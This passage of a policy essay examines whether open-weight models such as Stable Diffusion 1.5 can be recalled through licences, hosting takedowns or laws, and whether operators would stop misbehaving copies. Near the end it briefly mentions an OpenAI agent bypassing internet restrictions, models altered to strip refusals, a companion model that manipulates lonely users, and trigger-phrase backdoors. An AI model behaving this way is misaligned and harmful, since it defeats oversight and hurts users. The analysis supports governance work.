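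Besides sexual images, users missed being able to imitate particular artists. In version 1, adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a request produced images resembling the popular game artist's work, but this stopped working in version 2. Mostaque denied that Stability AI had removed any artists. He attributed the change to a new text encoder, the component that turns the words of a request into numbers. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data included many celebrities and artists, while version 2 used an open replacement whose data included far fewer. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, however, Stability AI removed most celebrity pictures and deleted famous modern artists' names from the image labels.

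Mostaque told critics that they could train the missing material back in, because adding something to a model is much easier than removing it. He was probably right, but people with bad intentions could do the same. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions.

A year later, version 1.5 was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse. The group attributed this to dissatisfaction with the later, more filtered versions. This is direct evidence that the safer replacement failed to displace the old model for the use that the filter was supposed to prevent. It is weaker evidence about other users, who may have moved on in large numbers without anyone recording it.

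### Abuse images in the training data, and Runway's deletion

The Stanford group made that judgement in a report on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). David Thiel examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to captioned images on the web, parts of which Stable Diffusion's developers had used for training. He compared the images with databases of known CSAM, then searched for similar ones and had outside organisations verify them. He found many hundreds of known instances. LAION (2024), the non-profit that made the dataset, gives his total as 1,008 links out of 5.8 billion.

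Thiel said that models built on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). "Where feasible" is a large qualification, since version 1.5 had by then been public for 14 months.

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day it learned of the findings in full, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links, including all of Thiel's. Many of the other removed links were probably already dead.

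LAION also gave people a way to repair the copies they already had, by comparing their old list with the new one and deleting whatever the new one lacks. LAION had removed tens of millions of harmless entries as well, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. This is about as good a correction as a publisher can offer after release, but it works only for people who run the comparison. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, images included, had abuse material in it unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

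Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. When LAION published the cleaned version, Thiel praised the improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Runway had removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, on Thursday 29 August 2024. It described this as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention the Stanford report. The removal came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still public. Runway may have planned the removal, or it may have been responding to criticism. Either way, it left the model up for eight months after Thiel's recommendation.

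### Version 1.5 after the deletion

Runway's page had been public for 22 months, far longer than Microsoft's pages for WizardLM-2 or VibeVoice, so copies were certain to exist. Some were soon easy to find. On Hugging Face's forum, the user aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted the model for further training and thought a licensing problem was blocking the download. Another user explained that Runway had deleted the page and gave the address of a copy on Hugging Face, under an account named after the model.

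Some uploaders explain their copies more carefully than others. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by the user flishh, reproduces one mirror's description, which says that the page has no connection with Runway. It also keeps the original warning that the training data included adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safety measures. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is an archive copy from the organisation behind ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. Comfy-Org says the model is several generations out of date and keeps it for uses such as testing old models. It describes one file as hash-identical to Runway's, meaning that the two match bit for bit.

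Exact copies are easy to find by their hashes, and Comfy-Org states openly what its file is. Hugging Face could remove such copies quickly, so leaving them up is at least partly a choice. It has not explained that choice, though it could point out that the licence allows redistribution and that Runway said it deleted the model for lack of maintenance, not abuse.

### Version 2 disappears as well

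Stability AI's own pages for version 2 lasted only a little longer. Its *stable-diffusion-2-1* page still offered all the files on 24 September 2025, but by 14 November users were reporting on Hugging Face's forum that this page and those for several related versions had vanished. The company must have removed them or made them private in between.

Stability AI's reason for removing version 2 is unclear. *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, a machine-generated web page, claims that the company wanted to consolidate its models and prepare for the European Union's AI Act. The page is poor evidence of what the company said, and it refers to a company statement without reproducing it. The explanation is plausible, because a company that no longer earns anything from an old model has little reason to accept legal duties for it. If it is correct, Stability AI removed version 2 because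 of its age and the cost of compliance, without anyone having to find a fault in its behavior.

The removal caused some unexpected failures. In another forum thread, *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user was trying to convert a version 2 add-on already saved on their computer. The software read the file, then stopped because it could not fetch a small settings file from Stability AI's page. A reply suggested using the settings file that came with the add-on instead.

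Something similar happened in an online course from Andrew Ng's DeepLearning.AI, where one exercise asks students to generate pictures of damaged food, such as a mango with a wormhole, to train a quality inspector. In *Repository Not Found for url*, the student xzhang14 reported that the exercise had stopped working because the course software was looking for version 2 on Hugging Face. A code in the error message dates the attempt to 15 December 2025. A staff member fixed the problem by adding a copy of the model to the course files.

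In both cases the deletion affected people who already had their own software and, in one case, their own files. It was the closest thing version 2 had to a remote off switch, but it worked by accident, only on people whose software checked the official page, and only until somebody supplied a local file. The course staff seem to have treated the missing model as a broken link, which was reasonable because nothing in the error message suggested that Stability AI wanted people to stop using it.

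Other copies of version 2 stayed available or soon appeared:

- rigvedrs (2025), in *Upload Stable Diffusion 2.1 model*, put one on Hugging Face on 27 November, within two weeks of the first complaints.
- Microsoft still listed version 2.1 in its catalogue in March 2026.
- Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, for a conversion that runs on Apple computers, was online in July 2026.
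- Another Hugging Face copy, with its own *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, was available in September 2026 to anyone willing to share their contact details.

People who had never downloaded anything lost the most. In February 2025, months before the files were removed, Gertie01 reported in the thread *Not working* that the online demo of version 2.1 had broken, and warned that people like them would probably give up AI art. In a later thread, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, a user who missed the model's colours and "creative freedom" asked whether someone could bring it back. Another user listed some mirrors, but these were no use to the first user, who asked whether they had to run on a computer at home and whether there was an online option.

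Some of these users don't think newer models have superseded the old ones. Many people rejected version 2 as a step backwards in 2022, but by 2025 it had admirers who thought everything since was worse. One of them wrote in *AI IS NOT ALL THAT* that "there is no replacement" for version 2.1. People have a reason to switch language models because a newer one usually does the old one's tasks better, but a newer image model may draw hands more accurately and still lack the look that somebody wants.

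### How many people still use the old versions

The available counts show that version 1.5 still has a substantial following, but not how large it is beside newer models.

Hugging Face lets visitors "like" a model. Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had about 11,200 likes on 25 August 2024, four days before the company deleted it. Stability AI's page for version 2.1 had about 4,030 in September 2025, although by then it had been up almost a year longer than Runway's page had when its likes were counted. This fits the view that version 2.1 never caught on as widely as its predecessor. But a like takes one click and stays in place after the person has moved to another model, so it measures past enthusiasm better than present use.

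Download counts are a better indication of use than the number of copies. In April 2025, eight months after the deletion, a copy of version 1.5 in the account ckpt had 9,410 downloads in a month, despite a blank description. That is about 13 times the monthly figure for the largest Galactica model. ZXC172 republished Comfy-Org's copy as *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, which had three downloads in a month in 2026. People who want the model evidently go to a few familiar repositories, so the number of copies is a poor guide to the number of users.

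Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users. Nobody seems to have compared total downloads of all the copies of version 1.5 with those of newer image models, so its current share is unknown.

The best count of version 1.5's derivatives is indirect. Refiners, a software project, publishes the model's text encoder as a separate file. In August 2026, Refiners' *Stable Diffusion 1.5* page on Hugging Face listed that file as one of 2,755 adapters, or add-ons, for a single base model, presumably version 1.5. If so, 2,755 is a minimum, because people also publish add-ons on other sites, such as Civitai, and some Hugging Face uploaders probably don't state which model theirs belongs to.

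Even if version 1.5's share has clearly fallen, its number of users might not have, because far more people make pictures with AI now than in 2022. For example, a model that went from 60% of one million users to 10% of ten million over three years would have grown from 600,000 users to a million. People who call an old model obsolete usually mean that its share has fallen, but the harm it can do depends on how many people use it.

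### Why people stay with an old model

One reason to keep using version 1.5, harmless in itself, is that it runs on modest hardware. It makes images of 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as the 1,024 by 1,024 that later models commonly produce, and its uploaders offer a smaller file for graphics cards with less memory. Companies have also adapted it to ordinary computers. Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, converted for Apple chips, was still online in September 2025. The team behind OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, updated its conversion, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, several months after Runway had deleted the original. For somebody with an old laptop, the practical alternative to version 1.5 may be a paid online service.

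*Add-ons.* Most add-ons work with only one family of models. A LoRA, for example, is made to fit the large tables of numbers, or matrices, in a particular family. It leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones, *B* and *A*, so the model calculates with *W* + *BA*. This works only if *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*. In one layer where version 1.5 takes in the text of a request, *W* has 320 rows and 768 columns, or 245,760 numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the LoRA stores 8 × (320 + 768) = 8,704 numbers for that layer, about 3.5% as many.

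Hobbyists can make and share these files easily because they are small. But the 768 columns match the text encoder in version 1.5, which represents each piece of text as a list of 768 numbers. The encoder in version 2 uses 1,024, so a LoRA for version 1.5 has the wrong shape for that layer in version 2, and *W* + *BA* cannot be computed. Even where the shapes match, the LoRA is a correction to one particular set of weights and gives poor results with very different ones.

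Anyone who moved to version 2 had to leave their add-ons behind or wait for somebody to retrain them. The more add-ons people made for version 1.5, the more users lost by switching, and the more attractive version 1.5 became to makers of new add-ons. A developer cannot easily break this cycle by publishing a better model. The cycle is harmless when the add-ons are watercolour styles, but it also keeps people using the old base model that their celebrity LoRAs need, and Civitai's ban on such LoRAs did not affect that model.

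Of the reasons people keep using older models, having fewer restrictions divides users most sharply. The commenters in the 2022 thread wanted to make artistic nudes, which are legal, and resented a rule designed for other people's misconduct. An illustrator had a different complaint because they liked what version 1 had learned from modern artists, though those artists might not consider that complaint harmless. But the same missing filter that the commenters wanted is also why people choose version 1.5 for explicit images, including fake ones of real people, and why Thiel wanted it out of circulation.

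The safety checker that came with version 1.5 does not help much here. It compares each finished picture with a hidden list of forbidden concepts, and the developers intended people to run it with the model, but it is a separate filter that users can leave out.

The description of version 1.5's training lists filters for image size, visual appeal and watermarks, but none for unsafe content. LAION later found that the great majority of the abuse images in its dataset had scored above 0.99 on the scale Stability AI used to filter unsafe content for version 2. Even version 2.1's relaxed threshold would have kept most of them out of training. The successor therefore improved on version 1.5 in the most important respect, and people who stay with version 1.5 for its lack of limits miss that improvement.

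*Reproducible research.* A scientist who has invented a way to control image models may need version 1.5 or 2 to compare it with earlier methods, much as researchers went on needing Duke's withdrawn footage. An exact copy is valuable for this, and a matching hash shows that the weights are the ones in the original paper. Safety researchers need old models too, for example to test whether they can remove a dangerous ability from a model that already has it. The course exercise with the mango also belongs in this category.

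Most people who still use the old versions have harmless reasons, which may explain why so few hosts have tried to remove them. But these users also keep the model available to others by maintaining mirrors, updating the software, and answering questions from people who cannot find the files. Anyone who wants version 1.5 for abuse can download it from the same mirrors.

The people who leave are also unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose 1% of a model's users chose it because it allows some kind of misuse, and a better model then appears without that ability. Nine in ten ordinary users switch, but only one in ten misusers do. Of every 100 original users, 9.9 ordinary users and 0.9 misusers remain. Total use has fallen by 89%, which would look like a great success on a chart of downloads, but misuse has fallen by only 10%, and misusers now make up about 8% of the remaining users.

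The numbers are invented, but the result would go in the same direction whenever the fault is what attracts some of the users. The UK institute's idea should work when nobody wants the fault, as with Galactica's invented references. The harm then falls as ordinary users leave, and a better model is probably the most effective correction available. With version 1.5, the safer replacement drew away the users who least needed a safer model.

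Under the licence, users should make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nobody checks whether they do, and version 2 no longer has an official page where a conscientious user could look. A hosting site could do more by gating the old versions, as one uploader has done with version 2.1 and LAION does with its cleaned dataset. Researchers would still get their files after filling in a form, but a person acting on a whim might not bother. The site would have to gate every popular copy at once, though, because a single open copy can draw thousands of downloads a month, even with a blank description.

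## Whether a licence or a law can recall copies

The Stable Diffusion licence includes a request that users keep up with the latest version, an attempt to influence copies already on their computers. Some developers have written stronger terms into their licences, and governments have adopted or proposed rules. These terms and rules work only if somebody can enforce them, which is much easier against Meta than against a hobbyist with a laptop.

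### The right to restrict a model remotely

The first Stable Diffusion models came with the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (August 2022) from CompVis, the research group at LMU Munich that helped develop the model. The licence lets anyone use, copy and adapt the model but forbids certain uses, such as exploiting minors, harassing people or giving medical advice. In paragraph 7, the licensor (the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner) claims a right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that breaks the licence and to update the model "through electronic means". Users must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version".

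Read literally, paragraph 7 lets the licensor switch the model off, but the released files contain no mechanism for doing so. Operators run the weights offline with software they choose, and the licensor has no list of the machines that hold them.

To enforce the clause, the developer would have to supply a program that checked for permission on the developer's server before each run. Operators could then use a different program, or delete the check if the code was public. Encrypting the weights and sending the key over the internet would not help much either, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the machine can save them at that point. Some processors can hide decrypted data from the machine's owner, but a model that ran only on those processors and only with the developer's permission would no longer be open-weight.

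Paragraph 7 also covers only uses that break the licence, so it gives the licensor no general right to retire a model it regrets releasing. Someone who makes watercolour images with version 1.5 breaks none of the use restrictions. The licensor could argue that this person should have moved to a newer version, but the licence defines the model as the weights that accompany it. Stability AI published version 2 separately, and the organisations behind version 1.5 disagreed about who had the right to release it.

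The copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", and the licence contains no duty to delete anything. A licensor could sue over a forbidden use, and a court could order the user to stop, but the licensor would first have to learn of the use and identify the user.

People who write such licences seem to know this. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, has a closely related licence. The notes on its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* page cite paragraph 7 as an example of what a licensor may choose to do about misuse. According to the notes, the restrictions deter people even if nobody enforces them, but they might not be enough once a model is openly available. A licence from BigCode, which develops models for writing code, includes the same right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", according to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB.

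*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of this family of licences, argues that no licence can give developers back the control they lose by releasing their work, but that a credible legal threat "can work surprisingly well" on people who read the terms and can be found and held to account. A company with a legal department fits that description much better than the anonymous uploader of a file called "Test model".

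### Licences that require deletion, and licences that never end

Meta's Llama licences go further. Under the licence for Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, Meta may terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, after which "you shall delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". This duty covers the copy itself, but it applies only to users who have broken the agreement. If Meta found that a Llama model gave dangerous medical advice, it could publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it could not use this clause to make a hospital that had complied with the licence delete its copy.

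Meta also has no way to check whether anyone has deleted the files. A large American company would probably delete them rather than face a lawsuit, since its staff know what it runs and might talk. The clause is much weaker against the users Meta would most want to stop. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Llama models even though the licence expressly forbids military use. To enforce deletion in such a case, Meta would have to find the machines and persuade a court with authority over them to act.

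Re-uploads also make licences harder to enforce, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and someone who gets the weights from a stranger's page may never have agreed to anything. Copyright would bind that person anyway, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a computer program produces them automatically. The Llama and Stable Diffusion licences both require people who redistribute the model to include the licence. A re-uploader who leaves it out breaks the terms, but people who download that copy may not know the terms exist.

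The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice and WizardLM-2, have no terms for recalling copies. The MIT licence lets anyone with a copy "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as they keep the licence notice. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, which ends only in narrow circumstances. The MIT licence does not include the word "irrevocable", so lawyers have argued over whether a developer could revoke it. A developer who tried would have to win that argument in court and then find the people who had copies.

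Microsoft could publish the next VibeVoice under stricter terms, but that would not change the terms on copies people already had. Partnership on AI advises developers to change a model's licence after release, but this too affects only people who take the model under the new licence.

### The European Union's power to request a recall

Governments can act regardless of what a developer's licence says. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lists this after milder requests to comply with the Act's obligations and to reduce a serious risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes it as the most extreme of the measures. The power has applied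 since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter.

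Restricting or withdrawing a model with published weights would fairly clearly mean taking down the provider's download pages, at least for people in the EU, much as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2. Offering the model for free does not exempt the developer, because making a model available on the market includes supplying it "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definition in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A hobbyist who re-uploads the files for no commercial purpose would probably fall outside that definition.

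Recall is harder to interpret because the Act defines it for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for models. Recalling a system means taking measures that aim to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. A company that had sold a diagnostic program to a hundred hospitals could do that. A provider that had published a model's weights could write to its known customers, ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove the model, and announce the fault publicly. These measures would aim at a recall but would not achieve one, and nobody has yet tested how much effort would satisfy the Commission. The provider could not rely on its licence either. Even Llama's deletion clause would not apply, because a request from the Commission is not a breach by the user.

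Article 93 is addressed to providers, so it gives the Commission no direct power over people who hold copies. Few people who publish derivatives count as providers. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, which is far more than a LoRA needs.

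National regulators' separate powers over finished AI systems might matter more. Regulators could order a company to take a chatbot off the market because of the model inside it. That would affect copies used in products, but not those on private laptops.

### California's shutdown duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Developers of open-weight models had objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's machines, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it. In the final version, a full shutdown covered the training of a model and any model or derivative "controlled by a developer".

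The amendment was reasonable, because a duty to shut down every copy would have effectively banned publishing the weights of such models. But for a published model, it limited the duty to the developer's own servers, where the developer could already switch the model off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted a year later, has no shutdown duty.

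### Making possession a crime

A law can also target whoever holds a copy, as British law does with images of child sexual abuse. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 1988 act makes possessing them a crime, and in 1994 Parliament extended the law to "pseudo-photographs", which include computer-made images that look like photographs. These laws already cover pictures made with AI, but not the model that produced them.

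The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the approach to AI tools. Al-Ahed News' *IWF Warns*, relaying a report by The Guardian, describes an offence of creating, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI system adapted to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The article also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

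The Act is now law, but its parts do not all start on the same day, and reports about the AI offence do not make its start date clear. Another part, which bans possession of certain pornographic images such as those depicting strangulation, came into force on 6 November 2026 and applies to people who already had the images. The law firm PCB Byrne advises in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that people should delete such images regardless of when they obtained them. The Ministry of Justice explains that possession is a continuing act, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*.

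If courts read "possessing" the same way for AI tools, somebody who in 2024 downloaded a model adapted for abuse images would have to delete it or risk prison. Of these measures, this would come closest to a legal recall, and it would not need the developer's help. It would work best on people who kept a file out of carelessness or curiosity. The police would still have to find copies held by people who wanted to keep them, and an offline model leaves few traces.

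The offence covers only systems adapted for abuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a general model, so holding a copy should not count, even though Thiel's group found it was the most popular choice for explicit images. Parliament could not easily extend the offence to such models without criminalising illustrators and researchers. In February 2026 another British law made it an offence to create a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without their consent, as Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* explains. That offence depends on what a person makes, so it applies whichever model they use.

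### What Washington did and proposed in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware, according to another article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A similar letter to Z.ai, even if the company had obeyed it, would not have stopped the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

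The Biden administration's export controls on the weights of large models avoided this problem by excluding open-weight models, according to *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that rescinds those controls altogether, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, members of the House of Representatives proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). For a hosted model, such an order could work as quickly as the June directive did. To affect published weights, the government would have to send orders to hosting sites, cloud companies and operators.

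In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that orders to hosting sites and cloud companies would be worthwhile. He objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He opposes a general ban on them but wants the government to ban any that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy replies that gun and copyright laws are useful even though people evade them. He thinks a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where most companies and ordinary users would not go.

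He is probably right about ordinary companies, but he goes too far in claiming that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a big cloud company's servers. People can share weights over BitTorrent without such a platform, and users moved some of Civitai's banned models to another site. A ban would therefore do little to keep a model from a few people who want it for an attack.

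Any such law might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any system for licensing them.

Much of the recent activity concerns Chinese models and their users. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over claims that they had copied American models' abilities (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). Officials have also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that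 they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Disclosure would not remove any copies, but it would create a public list of some of the businesses that run open-weight models, which the developers lack.

The strongest proposals came on 20 November 2026 in a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They think models will be harder to find and remove than radios on cell towers, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

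The report's recommendations include banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists these and adds that the Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. The government has power here because it operates the systems or is a customer of the operator. It can tell its staff to delete a file and refuse to pay a contractor who keeps it. The proposal targets models by country of origin, though, so it would not affect a faulty American model.

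On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding AI models to its list of export-controlled technologies and began requiring companies to register exports in the meantime, including those already under way (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The controls might keep future Chinese models from being published, but the ministry cannot recall copies already abroad.

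### Which of these reach a copy

| Means | Who can enforce it, and against whom | New distribution | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Stable Diffusion licence | The licensor, against users who break the terms | Must carry the use restrictions | A lawsuit could stop an identified user; the remote restriction has no mechanism |
| Llama licence | Meta, against users who break the terms | Ends for a user whose licence Meta terminates | That user must delete them, but Meta cannot check |
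| MIT and Apache 2.0 | The developer, only over matters such as a missing notice | Continues | Remain lawful to use |
| Article 93 of the AI Act | The European Commission, against providers | Provider can be made to stop | Unclear what a "recall" would require |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, against developers | No general ban | Only those the developer controls |
| UK offence covering AI tools for child abuse images | Police and prosecutors, against holders and suppliers | A crime | Possession is a crime, whenever the offence takes effect |
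| House committees' proposals | The US government, against its agencies and contractors | Unaffected for the public | Removal from government systems and sensitive infrastructure |

Developers have used the law against sites that offer weights, with limited results. Stability AI dropped its takedown request over Stable Diffusion 1.5. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked from a release meant for approved researchers. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice over a popular script for downloading them, but the files kept circulating over BitTorrent.

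No developer seems to have publicly used a licence to make an operator delete a published model, and the Commission has not announced using its recall power on one. The closest case is the exclusion of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. There is no public count of how many of those agencies had the weights on their own machines rather than using DeepSeek's app or website. An official whose agency bans the model can still run it on a home computer.

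## Whether the people who run copies would stop a misbehaving model

Laws and licences reach only some copies of a published model. Each of the others runs until its operator decides to stop it, which is easy because the operator can close the program or delete the file without asking anyone. The third step of the self-correction argument, that whoever wants to stop a model can stop it, therefore holds for each operator's own copy. The earlier steps, that the operator sees the misbehaviour and wants it to end, are more doubtful.

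Operators who misuse a model have no reason to stop it, because it is doing the harm they asked for. The US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could attack small, weakly defended computer systems "when directed to do so", and an operator who gave that direction would not want to stop the attack. A misaligned model does something its operator did not ask for and may not want. OpenAI counts it as misalignment when a model gets around restrictions or pursues goals beyond what people could reasonably expect, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The same model can be open to both misuse and misalignment.

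### When the misbehaviour harms the operator

Suppose an accounting firm runs an open-weight model as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent deletes client records. The firm would probably switch it off that day, whether or not the developer had said anything. If the firm had kept its previous model's files, it could go back to that model. OpenAI similarly went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the firm's change would affect only the firm itself.

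Many operators already have other models on their machines, so they could drop one with little disruption. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the company Censys, scanned the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own machine. Over 293 days it found 175,108 of them in 130 countries, and towards the end the average machine held about four models. The scan could find only machines left reachable from the internet, so it missed more careful operators.

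Even operators with a reason to act can be slow. The best evidence comes from security flaws in ordinary software, where the operator's own data are at risk and the fix is usually free. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), a research review, covers two severe flaws in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt connections. For one flaw, 30% of the computers still vulnerable four days after disclosure were also vulnerable about 180 days later. For the other, 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable after two days and 3% after 60, so roughly a quarter of the sites that missed the first two days had still not installed the fix after two months.

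These figures are old, and *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of web hosting companies, gives a more hopeful one. Fewer than 35% of the content management systems it checked (programs such as WordPress, used to build websites) were out of date. The researchers suggest this is partly because attackers often target these programs, so operators who don't update are likely to suffer for it, and partly because more of the programs now update themselves. Web server software, which is probably harder to attack remotely, was more often out of date.

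Downloaded weights do not update themselves, so the fear of harm is the only reason left for people to stop running a misbehaving model. The programs that run the weights are often out of date too. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* reports that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 Ollama servers had the latest release, and that the most common version was many releases old. The exact share deserves little weight because Malware Patrol sells security data and does not date its scan, but the result is consistent with the OpenSSL figures.

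Replacing a model is also more work than installing a patch. New weights can change every answer the model gives, so a company that has built a product on the old ones has to test the product again. An operator who has suffered no harm yet may well put off the replacement.

### When it harms other people

Someone who uses a model to write spam or run a fraud will keep using it for as long as it works. So will people who chose a model because its safeguards were gone, like those who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its lack of limits. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models that people have altered to remove refusals, and the number made by the most common method has grown about tenfold since 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Some people download these models only because they are tired of chatbots refusing harmless questions,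 but even they would not see the missing refusals as a fault to correct.

It is hard to measure how many operators have bad intentions. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report on the Ollama study, says the researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, equivalent to just under 2% of all the models observed. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not read the other prompts and a person can misuse a model without revealing it in the system prompt.

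An operator may also tolerate harm it did not intend. For example, a company might sell an AI companion built on an open-weight model that turns out to flatter lonely customers and discourage them from seeing friends. If those customers stay longer and pay more, the company has a reason to keep the model. A small company would also face much less public pressure to change course than OpenAI did over GPT-4o.

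A simple inequality describes the choice. Let *b* be what the operator gains by carrying on, *h* the harm to other people, and *s* the share of that harm that comes back to the operator through complaints, lawsuits, lost customers or a bad conscience. The operator has reason to stop when

*s* × *h* > *b*.

If a chatbot earns its operator $500 a month and does $10,000 of damage to others, the operator has reason to stop only if it bears more than 5% of the damage. A hospital would pass that threshold quickly because patients know where they were treated and can sue, but an anonymous operator might never reach it. The Ollama study could not classify the networks of between 16% and 19% of the machines it found, and SentinelLABS notes that security teams can often observe activity without being able to identify who is responsible. People can't send complaints to operators they can't identify,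 so *s*, the share of the damage an operator bears, is close to zero for those operators unless they care about the harm they cause.

Developers could publish tools and guidance that make it easier to stop a misbehaving model, or unnecessary to do so. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that AI companies are not responsible for every misuse of a released model but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide such help. Operators who profit from the harm are unlikely to use that help.

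### When nobody notices

Some faults, such as backdoors, would worry almost any operator who knew of them. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular phrase. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs for months, then insert a security hole when the phrase appears. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and re-upload, in several countries, which makes it easier for one person to slip in something harmful. The operator of the final copy may not know who the earlier contributors were.

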